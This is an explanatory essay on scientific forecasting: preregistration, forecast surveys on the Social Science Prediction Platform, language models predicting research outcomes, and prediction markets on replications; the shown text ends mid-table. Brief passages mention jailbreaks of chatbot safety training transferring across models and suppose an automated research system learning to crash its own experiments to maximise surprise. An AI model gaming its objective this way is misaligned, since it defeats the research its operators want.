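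Even prominent advocates of preregistration have failed to follow its rules. In 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a paper which reported that new findings in social science can be highly replicable and credited practices such as preregistration. One of the paper's authors was the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration. According to the retraction notice, the analyses behind the replicability claim were not preregistered, although the paper stated that they were. Jessica (2024) reviewed the case for the journal and writes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* that she looked for the registered plans of the pilot studies and found only a handful. She could check because the project's files were public, but the paper had already passed peer review.

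### Can a plan repair a weak theory?

In *Is preregistration worthwhile?*, the psychologist Aba Szollosi and colleagues (2020) raise a more basic objection, which would apply even if everyone followed their plans. They argue that a statistical test is informative only if the statistical model closely matches the theory behind it. When the match is loose, better statistics help little. They also see little reason to expect that writing a plan will lead to better theories.

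The researcher with the truth probe could register the layer, the sentences and the threshold, follow the plan exactly and get a score of 76%. The plan would rule out cheating. But if her theory is only that the model "represents truth", she can't predict the probe's score on chemistry from it, so she still wouldn't know what to conclude from the result.

In *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile*, Nosek and colleagues defend preregistration but don't address this objection directly. They claim that a plan shows readers how many tests the researcher intended to run and which analyses she added later. They also say that planning is a skill. Researchers who try to specify everything in advance can be surprised by how many of their past decisions depended on the data. Lakens (2025) complains in a set of slides that some critics call preregistration unnecessary because theory dictates the right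 comparisons, while others oppose it for the opposite reason. The critics can't all be right if their reasons conflict, but one group still could be.

Szollosi and colleagues seem right that a plan won't supply a missing theory, and Nosek and colleagues seem right that forking paths mislead people whether or not their theories are good. Credences can help with the theory, which preregistration doesn't address. If a researcher tries to write down how probable each score is under the general hypothesis and under the local one, and has no idea, she learns before running the experiment that her theory is too vague to test. She can complete a standard registration form without estimating these probabilities.

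Maziarz adds in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that preregistration does not change scientists' incentives. Registered reports partly address this problem, since researchers can publish them even when the prediction fails. But a researcher who only deposits a plan still has to persuade a journal to publish a null result.

### When another run costs pennies

In a clinical trial, a researcher can register her plan before the first patient enrolls, and she can't afford to run the trial again with a different design. Machine learning researchers usually have the data already and can repeat an experiment within hours. Their own safeguard is to judge a model on test data that they didn't use to build it.

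Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, show why this isn't always enough. Hofman and others had earlier tried to predict how widely people would share posts on social media. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten shares was right almost 100% of the time, largely because few posts do, while one that predicted the number of shares explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both models before using the test data could publish only the first result.

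Hofman and colleagues propose registering in two stages. Before training any model, the researcher states the question, the outcome, the data, the measure of success and the simpler methods she will compare with her own. After choosing a final model but before testing it, she records how she built it, whether she has already seen the test data and what she has changed since the first stage.

Six PhD students used a preregistration form for a study predicting depression from a survey of teenagers. Several needed reminders to commit to one option instead of listing a few. When asked what they would do if the test score disappointed them, three described going back to the test data, which would make a later score look better than it should. Five saw benefits in the form, but at least some evidently hadn't understood its purpose after a 90-minute session.

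*Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) argued for adopting registered reports in natural language processing. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) replied with a dialogue between a supporter and a sceptic. The sceptic notes that most papers reuse existing datasets, and that each dataset would support only one preregistered study if researchers had to register before the data was collected. He also worries that researchers would register ideas merely to claim them, and that a researcher who has publicly defended a hypothesis will work harder to rescue it.

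Søgaard and colleagues would require preregistration only for confirmatory research in which a false positive could do serious harm, such as work on legal or medical systems. Elsewhere, they think open sharing and fast replication correct mistakes easily enough. By their standard, a test of whether an AI system is safe to release seems to need a registered plan, since wrongly concluding that the system is safe could do serious harm and other people may not be able to repeat the test.

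Experiments that use AI models as subjects in psychological studies have the most room for error. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) measured anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number one has just seen, in language models under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could report three models that all anchored as humans do, and readers would think the finding was robust.

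John Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro answers that cheap experiments are easier for researchers to repeat until they like the result. Sceptics can rerun them cheaply too, but she doubts that busy reviewers will, and she is probably right. A bigger problem is that a researcher can run all 2,430 versions before registering the best one. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose the prompts and models they tried beforehand, but this works only if they are honest.

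Thomas and colleagues' proposal depends less on honesty, because most researchers can't try a model before its release. However, across the 20 models they tested, about a quarter of the successful hacks also worked on the next model. The six failures out of seven on Grok are too few to improve on that estimate, because they are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%. The method also can't help people who want to know how one particular model behaves, including most people who evaluate AI systems.

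Some evaluators have begun to register their tests anyway. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked the grading criteria for each test in a file before generating any of the data it reports, to guard against rewording a criterion that gave an inconvenient result. The emergent misalignment study preregistered some of its questions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, includes an item on whether the developers publicly registered their design before building the evaluation.

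### Dated notes without a registry

Hofman and colleagues suggest an even lighter method for people who write code, which is to save the completed forms with a date in the project's code repository. A researcher could also post her expectations online or send them to a colleague. This kind of informal preregistration takes minutes, and she can include credences without having to decide where they belong on a form.

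A researcher who writes her prediction in a private note instead of a registry can later edit or delete it. Version control software such as Git doesn't prevent this, because it takes the date of each saved version from her own computer and lets her rewrite the history. A copy on someone else's server is better evidence. She also has no form to remind her about excluded data and sample size, which are easy to forget when she is thinking about the result.

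Readers can't tell how many predictions a researcher wrote down. Someone who records ten predictions in separate private files can show people only the two that came true. Registries only partly prevent this, because AsPredicted lets researchers keep their plans private indefinitely. OSF makes plans public within four years, although researchers can sometimes withdraw a plan and leave only minimal details.

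None of this matters much if she only wants to check her own memory, but if she wants other people to believe her, she can send the note before the run to a colleague who expects the opposite result and has good reason to keep it.

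## Forecasts of results from outside researchers and language models

To answer a reviewer who calls a finding obvious, a researcher needs forecasts from many people who had not yet seen the result. A colleague who expected the opposite result can vouch for her note, but one colleague's opinion does not show what the field expected. She can collect forecasts with a survey, and she can now ask language models as well.

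### Why ask people who are not running the study?

DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, proposed that social scientists routinely collect forecasts of research results. Readers judge a new result partly by how far it departs from what they already believed, but they usually do so after seeing it, when hindsight bias has already changed their view. Forecasts made beforehand give them a fixed record to compare the result with.

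In *How can you use the Social Science Prediction Platform for development papers?*, McKenzie and Miguel write that development economists are told their results are obvious whichever way a trial turns out. If a programme helps, people say that giving things to the poor obviously makes them better off, and if it doesn't, they say it was bound to fail because it left the underlying problems alone. Critics who have to forecast a number before the trial commit themselves to one of these replies.

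DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt suggest comparing an experiment's result with the average forecast as well as with zero. This could make the most difference to null results, which journals are reluctant to publish. Suppose experts expect a training programme to raise earnings by 0.15 standard deviations, and a trial finds a rise of 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.10. The effect can't be distinguished from zero, but the interval excludes the experts' forecast, so they have learned that the programme probably raises earnings less than they expected. If the trial were too small and the interval ran from −0.14 to 0.18, the result would be compatible with both the forecast and no effect, and they would learn little even with the forecast to compare it with.

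McKenzie and Miguel describe several trials in which forecasts showed that the results were unexpected. McKenzie and his co-authors tested three ways of reducing irregular migration from The Gambia and found smaller effects than experts had predicted. Deserranno and colleagues (2024) compared three incentive schemes for community health workers and their supervisors in Sierra Leone, and the most successful was not the one most forecasters had favoured. Miguel and his co-authors found that housing subsidies for refugees in Jordan had null and even negative effects, and could compare these with the more optimistic predictions of researchers and policy experts.

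Forecasts can also help researchers decide what to test. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt imagine a team with a dozen ideas for recruiting a more diverse police force, but only enough participants to test three. The team could drop the ideas that its most accurate forecasters expect to fail, or choose the ideas it would learn most from testing. If nearly everyone expects a planned programme to have no effect, its designers may still have time to strengthen it or enlarge the sample. In her article for The Conversation, Vivalt adds that a result that surprises experts may be a sign of a problem with the study.

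### From the study description to the feedback

DellaVigna and Vivalt lead the Social Science Prediction Platform, a free website that opened in 2020 to collect forecasts of this kind. Its users have made 76,313 predictions about 150 studies.

One of its surveys, *AI Memory, Confirmation Bias, and Polarization*, describes an experiment in which 1,000 Americans discussed Donald Trump's economic and trade policies with an AI interviewer, then predicted whether his approval ratings on those topics would rise or fall. Some made their predictions without AI. The rest could consult an AI assistant, which had access to the earlier interview for only some of them. Forecasters read this description and predict how the assistant's memory affected its use, its predictions, and the participants' beliefs and confidence. They receive $5 for the survey, which takes about ten minutes.

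The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Forecasting Survey Guide* recommends a survey in three parts. Forecasters first read one or two pages about the study's participants, sample size, treatments and timing. They then learn how the researchers will measure the outcome. Finally, they enter a number or move a slider, either in the outcome's own units or in standard deviations. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, randomly varied such features in surveys about three registered reports. These features generally had little effect on the forecasts, although the slider's width had some.

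By default, forecasters also rate their confidence on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely", and say whether they have done research on the topic or in the study's location. The people who wrote the survey mark a few questions as key, usually including the main outcome, and the platform later asks them to report those results.

Authors may collect forecasts before the study begins, during it, or after they have the final data but before they look at it. The guide advises against waiting until they know the results, unless they chose the questions in advance, because they might ask only about the unusual findings. An author who has just found no effect, for example, would be tempted to ask the question that makes the finding look most surprising.

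The platform also records when authors receive the forecasts, which can be straight away or on a later date they set. In *Emerging benefits and insights from a year of forecasting*, Hoeberling explains that some authors want to prove they had not seen the forecasts while they were still making choices that could affect the result. Authors who want to use the forecasts to improve the design have to look early, and so give up that proof. Once the study is finished, authors can share its results with the forecasters, who see their own answers beside the average forecast and the actual result.

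Forecasters on the Social Science Prediction Platform don't see one another's answers. The team explains in the platform's *FAQ* that it doesn't run a prediction market because people would see others' best guesses before making their own. The *Journal of Development Economics* now encourages authors to post a survey once it has accepted their plan for a registered report, so a study can have both a fixed analysis and a record of what outsiders expected it to find.

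### What 53,298 forecasts revealed

In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects that researchers posted on the platform from 2020 to 2024. The projects attracted 53,298 forecasts from more than 4,700 people, and 66 had results to compare with the forecasts. Before releasing their findings, DellaVigna and Vivalt followed their own advice and invited users to predict how accurate the platform's forecasters had been, through a survey on the platform called *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results*.

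Forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments on average, but their average forecasts predicted quite well which treatments would have larger effects. The sample may understate their optimism because 34 projects had no results. Those projects may simply have been unfinished, but if researchers are slower to report disappointing findings, the missing results will include more of the small effects that forecasters failed to expect.

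Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but experts in a study's own field did no better than other forecasters. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes an earlier experiment in which DellaVigna and Pope asked people to predict how 18 treatments would work. The experts were fairly accurate, but highly cited researchers did no better than their colleagues, and PhD students tended to do best.

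People who forecast one study accurately tended to be accurate on others, which allowed DellaVigna and Vivalt to identify a group of "superforecasters". A panel of motivated, regular forecasters also did better than the rest, but regular forecasters outside the panel did not, so practice alone doesn't seem to explain the panel's success. How the platform chose and paid its members may matter more.

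The most confident forecasters were less accurate. The platform follows the same people across studies, which allowed Vivalt (2025) to trace this pattern to overconfident individuals. Anyone combining forecasts should therefore give more weight to people who have been accurate before, rather than to those who sound confident.

Averaging forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel. Suppose a treatment's true effect is 0.10 standard deviations, while forecasts average 0.20 and vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.15. A single forecaster's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 0.18. It falls to 0.11 for the average of ten independent forecasters and to 0.10 for the average of thirty. Recruiting thousands more would hardly reduce it further, because the remaining error comes from shared optimism.

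Shared optimism matters less when forecasters are asked which of two treatments will work better, because it inflates both forecasts. *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds* examines such comparisons using 9,295 forecasts from 863 academic experts, covering trials in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. 65% of individual experts identified the better of two policies, while the average forecast of 30 experts identified it 86% of the time. If the experts' errors had been independent and all the comparisons equally hard, the average would have been right about 98% of the time. The experts probably share some mistaken ideas about which policies work, as well as a general optimism.

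DellaVigna and Vivalt correct for the general optimism by shrinking the forecasts towards more realistic values and giving more weight to accurate forecasters. The correction greatly affects how large an experiment needs to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations with the usual 5% test, a researcher needs about 390 people in each of two groups. If the true effect is only 0.10, she needs about 1,570 per group, and with 390 she has only a 29% chance of detecting it. A researcher who plans her study around an uncorrected forecast could easily get a null result just because her sample is too small.

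Good forecasts may not require experts. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists predicted no better than simple rules and models, and often worse. They too overestimated how well interventions work. This weakens the case for using expert forecasts to choose policies, but experts' beliefs are still worth recording because the record shows when a result corrects a mistaken expectation.

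### Whose surprise does a survey measure?

A forecast survey records the expectations of the people who answered it, who may not be representative of the field. Hoeberling reports that 64% of forecasters in the Social Science Prediction Platform's first year were economists and 16% were psychologists. Since then, the paid panel has come to supply most of the answers. The ten most active users on the platform's *Top Forecasters* (2025) page had made 5,322 predictions in total, and each had forecast at least 58 studies.

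This creates a conflict between two uses of the forecasts. A researcher who wants the best estimate of her result should ask the panel. If she wants to answer a reviewer who says that everyone in development economics already knew the result, she needs a broad sample of development economists, including those who forecast inaccurately. She can choose whom to survey, but she then has to persuade them to reply.

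The forecasters also know much less than the author. A one- or two-page description leaves out details such as half the trainers quitting in the second week, or a pilot study going badly. When forecasters predicted the effects of a health programme on HIV testing in Mozambique, for instance, nobody yet knew how closely the programme would follow its design. If a programme fails because its staff never delivered it, forecasters who assumed normal delivery will be surprised, but they have no reason to change their beliefs about programmes of that kind.

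For the same reason, other forecasters' surprise at a result can't replace the author's. The researcher with the truth probe gave a 10% chance to a score below 60%. If she had surveyed forty colleagues and they had given it 40% on average, a score of 55% would carry 3.32 bits of surprise for her but only 1.32 for someone with the colleagues' average credence. Their forecasts would suggest that she could have foreseen the failure, but she couldn't learn from them what she had believed. Without a note of her own forecast, she might misremember their doubts as hers.

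She would have had to ask her colleagues for probabilities to make this comparison. Many surveys on the platform ask for a single number and a rough rating of confidence, which aren't enough to calculate anyone's surprisal. The spread of answers across people doesn't solve this, because it measures disagreement, not how unsure each person is. Forty people who all answer 0.20 may each be very unsure. An average can also hide disagreement. If half the forecasters expect an effect of 0.40 and half expect none, the average is 0.20, and a null result surprises only half of them.

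This general optimism makes null results harder to interpret. If forecasters usually expect too much, most trials will come in below the average forecast, so a result "smaller than experts predicted" is ordinary. A fairer test would compare the effect with a forecast shrunk beforehand, based on forecasting errors from earlier studies. A null result well below even the corrected forecast is surprising, but one below only the raw forecast is further evidence of the optimism that the platform has already established.

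Brian Nosek, who heads the Center for Open Science, warned in the interview with Behavioral Scientist that forecasters can agree and still be wrong, and that scientists still have to value people who defy the consensus. If funders used forecasts to reject every study that most experts expected to fail, they would reject the studies most capable of proving the experts wrong.

### Language models and pairs of research ideas

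A forecast survey takes weeks and uses other people's time, whereas a language model can read the whole study plan and produce a forecast within minutes. Such forecasts would be especially useful in AI research, where automated systems now propose hundreds of ideas that nobody has the resources to test.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether models could predict which of two competing methods would work better. The pairs came from conference papers and included, for example, two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training. For each pair, a model read the research goal and a description of both methods without their results, then predicted which would do better on more benchmarks. Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. This system was right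 on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

Models without the special training did no better than guessing, even with the search tool, though the scoring was strict. Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and marked the model wrong if its answers conflicted. A model that guessed separately each time would have scored about 25%. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, so its answers were fairly consistent, but no more accurate than picking one idea from each pair at random. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

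To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers who worked on language models and related systems. Five researchers who knew the area judged each of the 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each judgement. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right for 29 (64.4%), a gap that could well be due to chance. Taking only the best expert on each topic raised the human score to 60%, but Wen and colleagues picked those experts by their scores on the same pairs, so that figure is biased upward.

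The experts' low accuracy is in some ways the more surprising result, because specialists with typical publication records might be expected to do better than a coin flip, and a majority vote of five should have cancelled some individual mistakes. This supports Rohin Shah's account that he could seldom have predicted how the first attempt at one of his own projects would turn out. With only 45 pairs, though, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%.

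A model might do well on such a test without understanding the ideas, for example by learning that the newer method usually wins, since researchers seldom publish a method that loses to the old ones. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that the system did about as well when the older idea had won. It was also robust to adding famous laboratories' names to the descriptions of losing ideas. The researchers then had a language model propose other shortcuts and kept 289 for testing. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where a shortcut gave the right answer and 68.5% where it gave the wrong one. The system therefore seems to rely somewhat on surface features, but it still does much better than chance when those features favor the wrong answer.

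Much smaller models can learn the task too. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. After training on these pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters chose the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 without that training. When they also trained the small model to explain its reasoning, it was right 71.35% of the time. A researcher who wants to learn from a forecast may prefer that version because she can check its reasons against the result.

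Experiments in the natural sciences look harder to predict. On SciPredict (2026), a benchmark of experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, models were right 14 to 26% of the time and human experts about 20%. These figures are not directly comparable with those for pairs of ideas, where random guessing is right half the time.

### When a model has already read the result

If a model's training text included a paper's results, the model may be reproducing them instead of predicting them. This is called leakage, and it resembles hindsight bias in people. Fischhoff told students to answer as if they had never read the outcome of a war, and they could not. Telling a language model to ignore results in its training text is no more dependable, and the model may be unable to identify the source of its answer.

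Language models have one advantage over human forecasters, which is that a researcher can still get an uninformed forecast from an older model after a result is published. A model normally learns nothing after its training cut-off, the date when its developer stops adding text to its training data, unless someone trains it further or lets it search. Keeping a human expert from learning about a published result is less reliable. A researcher who forgot to record what outsiders expected can therefore ask a model whose cut-off came before the result, though its forecast can't stand in for her own or her field's.

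Every pair in Wen and colleagues' test included at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, GPT-4.1's cut-off date, and the search tool could retrieve only papers from before then. Mule and colleagues kept the ideas in their training and test sets separate but drew both from the same years. GPT-5 or the small model could already have been exposed to many of the test results. Mule and colleagues also tried 705 pairs from other fields, taken from papers published in 2024 or later, and report that the skill carried over. But models released in 2025 could have been trained on papers from 2024, so this is only a partial safeguard.

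The wording of a question can also reveal the result. In both studies, a language model wrote the descriptions of the ideas after reading papers that contained the results. The researchers told the model to leave the results out, and people checked the test descriptions, but a writer who knows which method did better may still describe it more favourably. Researchers who write a forecast survey after seeing their data can reveal the answer in the same way.

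The cleanest test uses unpublished ideas. Wen and colleagues obtained 35 such ideas from an earlier project in which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. Excluding ties, the system picked the winner in 21 of 33 comparisons, or 63.6%. Its true accuracy could be between about 47% and 78%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. The result is encouraging, but the 77% from published papers is much better established, although that figure depends on the dates and descriptions being clean.

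### Newer models and trials in economics

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested much newer models and took more precautions. She looked for studies that had registered plans and whose results first became public in 2026. The models read the plans, without web access, and predicted the size of each effect along with a range of likely values. Claude Opus 5 drafted the questions, and GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the forecasters, reviewed them. Both worked from the plans without the finished papers, so the wording was less likely to give away the results.

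Matching the questions to the results took a lot of work. The two models produced 14,103 questions about 39 papers, but most had no unique numerical answer in the finished paper. Vivalt kept 1,459 questions from 36 papers for her main analysis. The reviewers who judged whether a question matched a result did not see the forecasts, so they could not use a loose match to excuse a bad forecast or accept a lucky one. The number of dropped questions also shows that registered plans seldom specify a prediction precisely enough for someone else to resolve it.

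For each model, she used only papers whose results appeared after the cut-off its developer had reported. The table below covers results released since May 2026, after every model's reported cut-off. It gives the average squared error in standard deviations, with each paper counting equally. The last column subtracts the error due to chance in the trials, which even someone who knew the true effect could not predict. That column includes only the questions for which this subtraction was possible.

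| Forecaster | Squared error | Squared error without chance in the trials |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.0162 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 39% lower than that from always predicting the average effect in the other papers, and 55% lower excluding error due to chance in the trials. Half its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. The newer models did better than GPT-5.1 but differed little from one another. The comparison covers only 21 papers, and a few badly predicted papers account for much of the error.

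The models' 80% ranges also contained the result about 80% of the time, and they were wider for effects that proved harder to predict. A researcher can therefore use a model's range to estimate how surprising her result would be to a well-informed outsider, which she can't do with a single number. Among people on the prediction platform, by contrast, higher confidence went with lower accuracy.

Leakage remains possible because a result may circulate before its official release. Vivalt searched for earlier public reports of each study and excluded papers that had any. She also asked the models whether they recalled any results. They recalled none for the papers she kept but some for papers she had already excluded, which suggests that the question is worth asking. She then inspected papers with many nearly exact forecasts and repeated the analysis without the most accurately predicted papers.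 A leaked result would produce a suspiciously small error, but one leaked paper would change the average error little because a few large errors dominate it.

These comparisons are with simple rules, and a rule that always predicts zero is easy to beat. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament* cites recent work suggesting that language models forecast the effects of survey experiments no worse than humans do. The tournament itself, due to open in December 2026 with $500,000 in prizes, should provide a stricter test. Teams will receive the plans of unfinished trials and submit forecasts by March 2027. The organisers will drop any trial whose results come out before the deadline, so models will have no public results to learn from and their cut-off dates will hardly matter.

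If models keep forecasting this well, every registered plan can include a forecast at almost no cost. Vivalt found that forecasts were more accurate for longer plans, so researchers also have a reason to write more detailed plans. But a researcher should write down her own probabilities before she reads the model's, so that its forecast doesn't influence hers.

Vivalt asks what economists gain from studies that only slightly change anyone's expectations if a model can already forecast the results so well. She also asks whether they should attempt more ambitious studies. Studies with expected results can still be useful, because a policymaker may need a precise estimate of the effect. But researchers who want their field to learn quickly could use forecasts to find the experiments whose results are hardest to predict.

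### Searching for the largest change of belief

Some automated research systems already look for surprising results. *Open-ended Scientific Discovery via Bayesian Surprise* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explores a dataset without a question from a human. The system proposes a hypothesis and asks a language model many times whether it is true. It then runs an analysis, shows the model the results and asks again. The more the model's belief changes, the more the system favours related hypotheses in its next steps.

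This measure differs from surprisal, which depends only on how improbable the result was. For a hypothesis that is either true or false, if a result moves someone's credence from p to q, the change of belief in bits is:

q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For the researcher with the truth probe, scores of 55% and 97% are equally improbable, but they would change her credence in the general hypothesis by different amounts. A 55% score would lower it from 50% to 10%, a change of 0.53 bits, while a 97% score would raise it only to 65%, a change of 0.07 bits. A crashed run is the most improbable outcome in her note, but it would not change her belief. A system that searched for high surprisal might therefore learn to crash its own experiments, an incentive that searching for changed beliefs would remove.

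Her change of belief, averaged over all possible results, is 0.19 bits, the same value that Lindley's measure gave for the experiment. She can calculate this average before the run, but she learns the actual change only afterwards. An automated system works around this by trying many analyses that take little compute and searching further wherever earlier ones shifted the model's probability estimates.

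Leakage does less harm in a system that rewards surprise than in a forecasting test. If the model's training data already included a finding, its belief will barely move, and the system will pass over something that was not new anyway. False surprises are a bigger danger. A coding error can contradict a well-founded belief as strongly as a discovery can, and a model that accepts the output too readily will revise its belief by a large amount. The system therefore needs to repeat an analysis before building on the result, as Dunbar's biologists did with many of their unexpected findings.

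The human specialists Agarwal and colleagues consulted found about two-thirds of the system's discoveries surprising. The model's change of belief is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to what will surprise people. A finding can change the model's belief merely because the model had too little information about the field, even though someone who works in that field would have expected it.

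## Prediction markets on research outcomes

People who answer a forecast survey usually lose nothing by being wrong. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, the economist Robin Hanson (1990) complains that universities and journals reward researchers more for telling a good story than for being right, and proposes that scientists bet on disputed questions. The public could then read the odds as a measure of what informed people believed, and anyone who thought the odds were wrong could make money by correcting them.

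### Bets on disputed questions

Hanson found a precedent for betting on research outcomes from about 1651. Chemical physicians, whom the British medical schools would not let teach, challenged the schools' doctors to divide 200 or 500 poor patients by lot, treat half each and count the funerals. The winner would receive 300 florins. Hanson also imagines a market on Alfred Wegener's 1915 theory of continental drift, which other scientists called impossible and began to take seriously only in the 1960s. Wegener could have offered odds implying at least a 20% chance that he was right. His opponents would have had to accept that figure or bet against him, and historians would now know how improbable they really thought his theory was.

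In Hanson's scheme, a bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One coupon is worth $10 if it rains next Monday and the other is worth $10 if it doesn't, so the bank takes no risk. People can trade the coupons.

A contract on a replication might pay $1 if a repeat of the study confirms the original finding, and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the finding has a 60% chance of being confirmed expects to gain 10 cents on every contract she buys at 50 cents. Her purchases raise the price, and more sceptical traders lower it by selling. When nobody wants to risk more money at the current price, that price is a rough average of the traders' probability estimates, with more weight on those who staked more.

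Scientists first tried prediction markets on replications because of a conversation in a bar, according to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015), which quotes an article in The Atlantic. The economist Anna Dreber was describing a psychology study that she thought was "cute, but unlikely to be true", and wondered how good her instincts were. Her friend Thomas Pfeiffer brought up Hanson's paper.

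### A program that always quotes a price

A market on a psychology experiment may attract only a few dozen traders, so someone who wants to buy may find nobody selling. Organisers therefore use an automated market maker, a program that will always trade and that raises its price as people buy. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes the version that the replication markets use, and Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, give its formulas. Let Y be the number of contracts in traders' hands that pay $1 if the finding replicates, and N the number that pay $1 if it doesn't. The program calculates a cost C and a price p:

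C = b ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

p = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

A trader pays the value of C after her trade minus its value before. The organiser chooses b, which controls how much trading it takes to move the price.

Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 0.50 and C is 100 ln 2, or 69.3. A trader who thinks the finding has a 70% chance of replicating wants to buy until the price is 0.70. The price reaches 0.70 when Y/100 equals ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.847, so she buys 84.7 contracts. C rises to 120.4 and she pays the difference, $51.1. That averages about 60 cents per contract, because the price climbed from 50 to 70 cents while she was buying.

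If the finding replicates, she collects $84.7 and makes a profit of $33.6. If it fails, she loses her $51.1. Since she believes the probability of replication is 0.70, her expected profit is 0.70 × 33.6 − 0.30 × 51.1, or about $8.2. If she had kept buying until the price was 0.90, she would have stood to gain $58.8 or lose $160.9, with an expected loss of about $7. Her expected profit is highest if she stops buying when the price reaches 0.70, the probability she believes.

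This rule pays traders according to the logarithmic score. Her profit of $33.6 equals 100 ln(0.70/0.50), so it depends on how far she lowered the surprisal of the actual outcome. She lowered it from 1 bit to 0.51 bits, and with b at 100, each bit is worth $69.3.

Suppose a second trader thinks the chance is only 60%. She spends $15.4 on 44.2 contracts that pay if the finding fails, which brings the price down to 0.60. If the finding replicates, she loses her $15.4, and the market's sponsor loses $33.6 − $15.4 = $18.2. The sponsor would have lost the same amount if one person had moved the price straight from 0.50 to 0.60, because the loss depends only on the first and last prices, however many people trade in between. The sponsor loses the most, 100 ln 2 or about $69, if traders push the price all the way to the right answer.

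Chen and Pennock say that choosing b is more art than science. If b is too small, a few trades make the price jump, and if b is too large, even heavy trading hardly moves the price. They also note that trading honestly is guaranteed to be the best strategy only for someone who trades once. A trader who can return might push the price the wrong way, wait for others to follow, and profit by correcting their mistake.

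### Markets on 103 published findings

*Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) describes markets on 44 studies from three leading psychology journals, all of which a large project was about to repeat. The markets ran for two weeks in November 2012, with 47 active traders, and two weeks in October 2014, with 45. Each trader received $100 to bet with and could read about each original study and the plan for repeating it. A finding counted as replicated if the new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

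By the time Dreber and colleagues published, 41 of the replications were complete and 16 had succeeded. If a final price above 0.50 counts as a prediction of success, the market was correct for 29 of the 41 (71%). The traders had also estimated the probabilities of success in a survey before trading began. The average survey answer was correct for 23 of 40 findings (58%), and giving more weight to people who called themselves experts lowered that to 20.

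Traders in the markets run by Dreber and colleagues expected many replications to fail, but noticeably more failed than they expected. Prices averaged 0.55, which implies that about 23 of the 41 findings would replicate, and only 16 did. If the prices had been accurate and the results independent, 16 or fewer successes would have happened only about 2 or 3% of the time. This is evidence against Dreber and colleagues' claim that the low replication rate should not surprise psychologists because it is consistent with what the traders believed.

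A price is the probability that a study will replicate, not that its hypothesis is true. Suppose a replication has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If t is the probability that the effect is real, a price of 0.55 means that 0.90t + 0.05(1 − t) = 0.55, so t is 59%. If the original study had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the hypothesis had only an 8% probability of being true before that study. By similar reasoning, Dreber and colleagues estimate that the hypotheses had a median probability of 9% before the first study and 56% after it.

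The 9% estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate of false alarms. If researchers reported the best of five outcomes, that rate would be 23%, and the same price of 0.55 would imply a starting probability of 29%. Psychologists may therefore have been testing more plausible ideas than the estimate suggests, but less strictly.

Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled these markets with three later sets. Camerer and colleagues ran markets on economics experiments (2016) and on social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* (2018). Forsell and colleagues (2019) ran them on psychology findings that many laboratories repeated together.

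| Markets | Findings | Replicated | Average price | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreber and colleagues (2015) | 40 | 15 (38%) | 0.56 | 28 (70%) | 23 (58%) |
| Camerer and colleagues (2016) | 18 | 11 (61%) | 0.75 | 11 (61%) | 11 (61%) |
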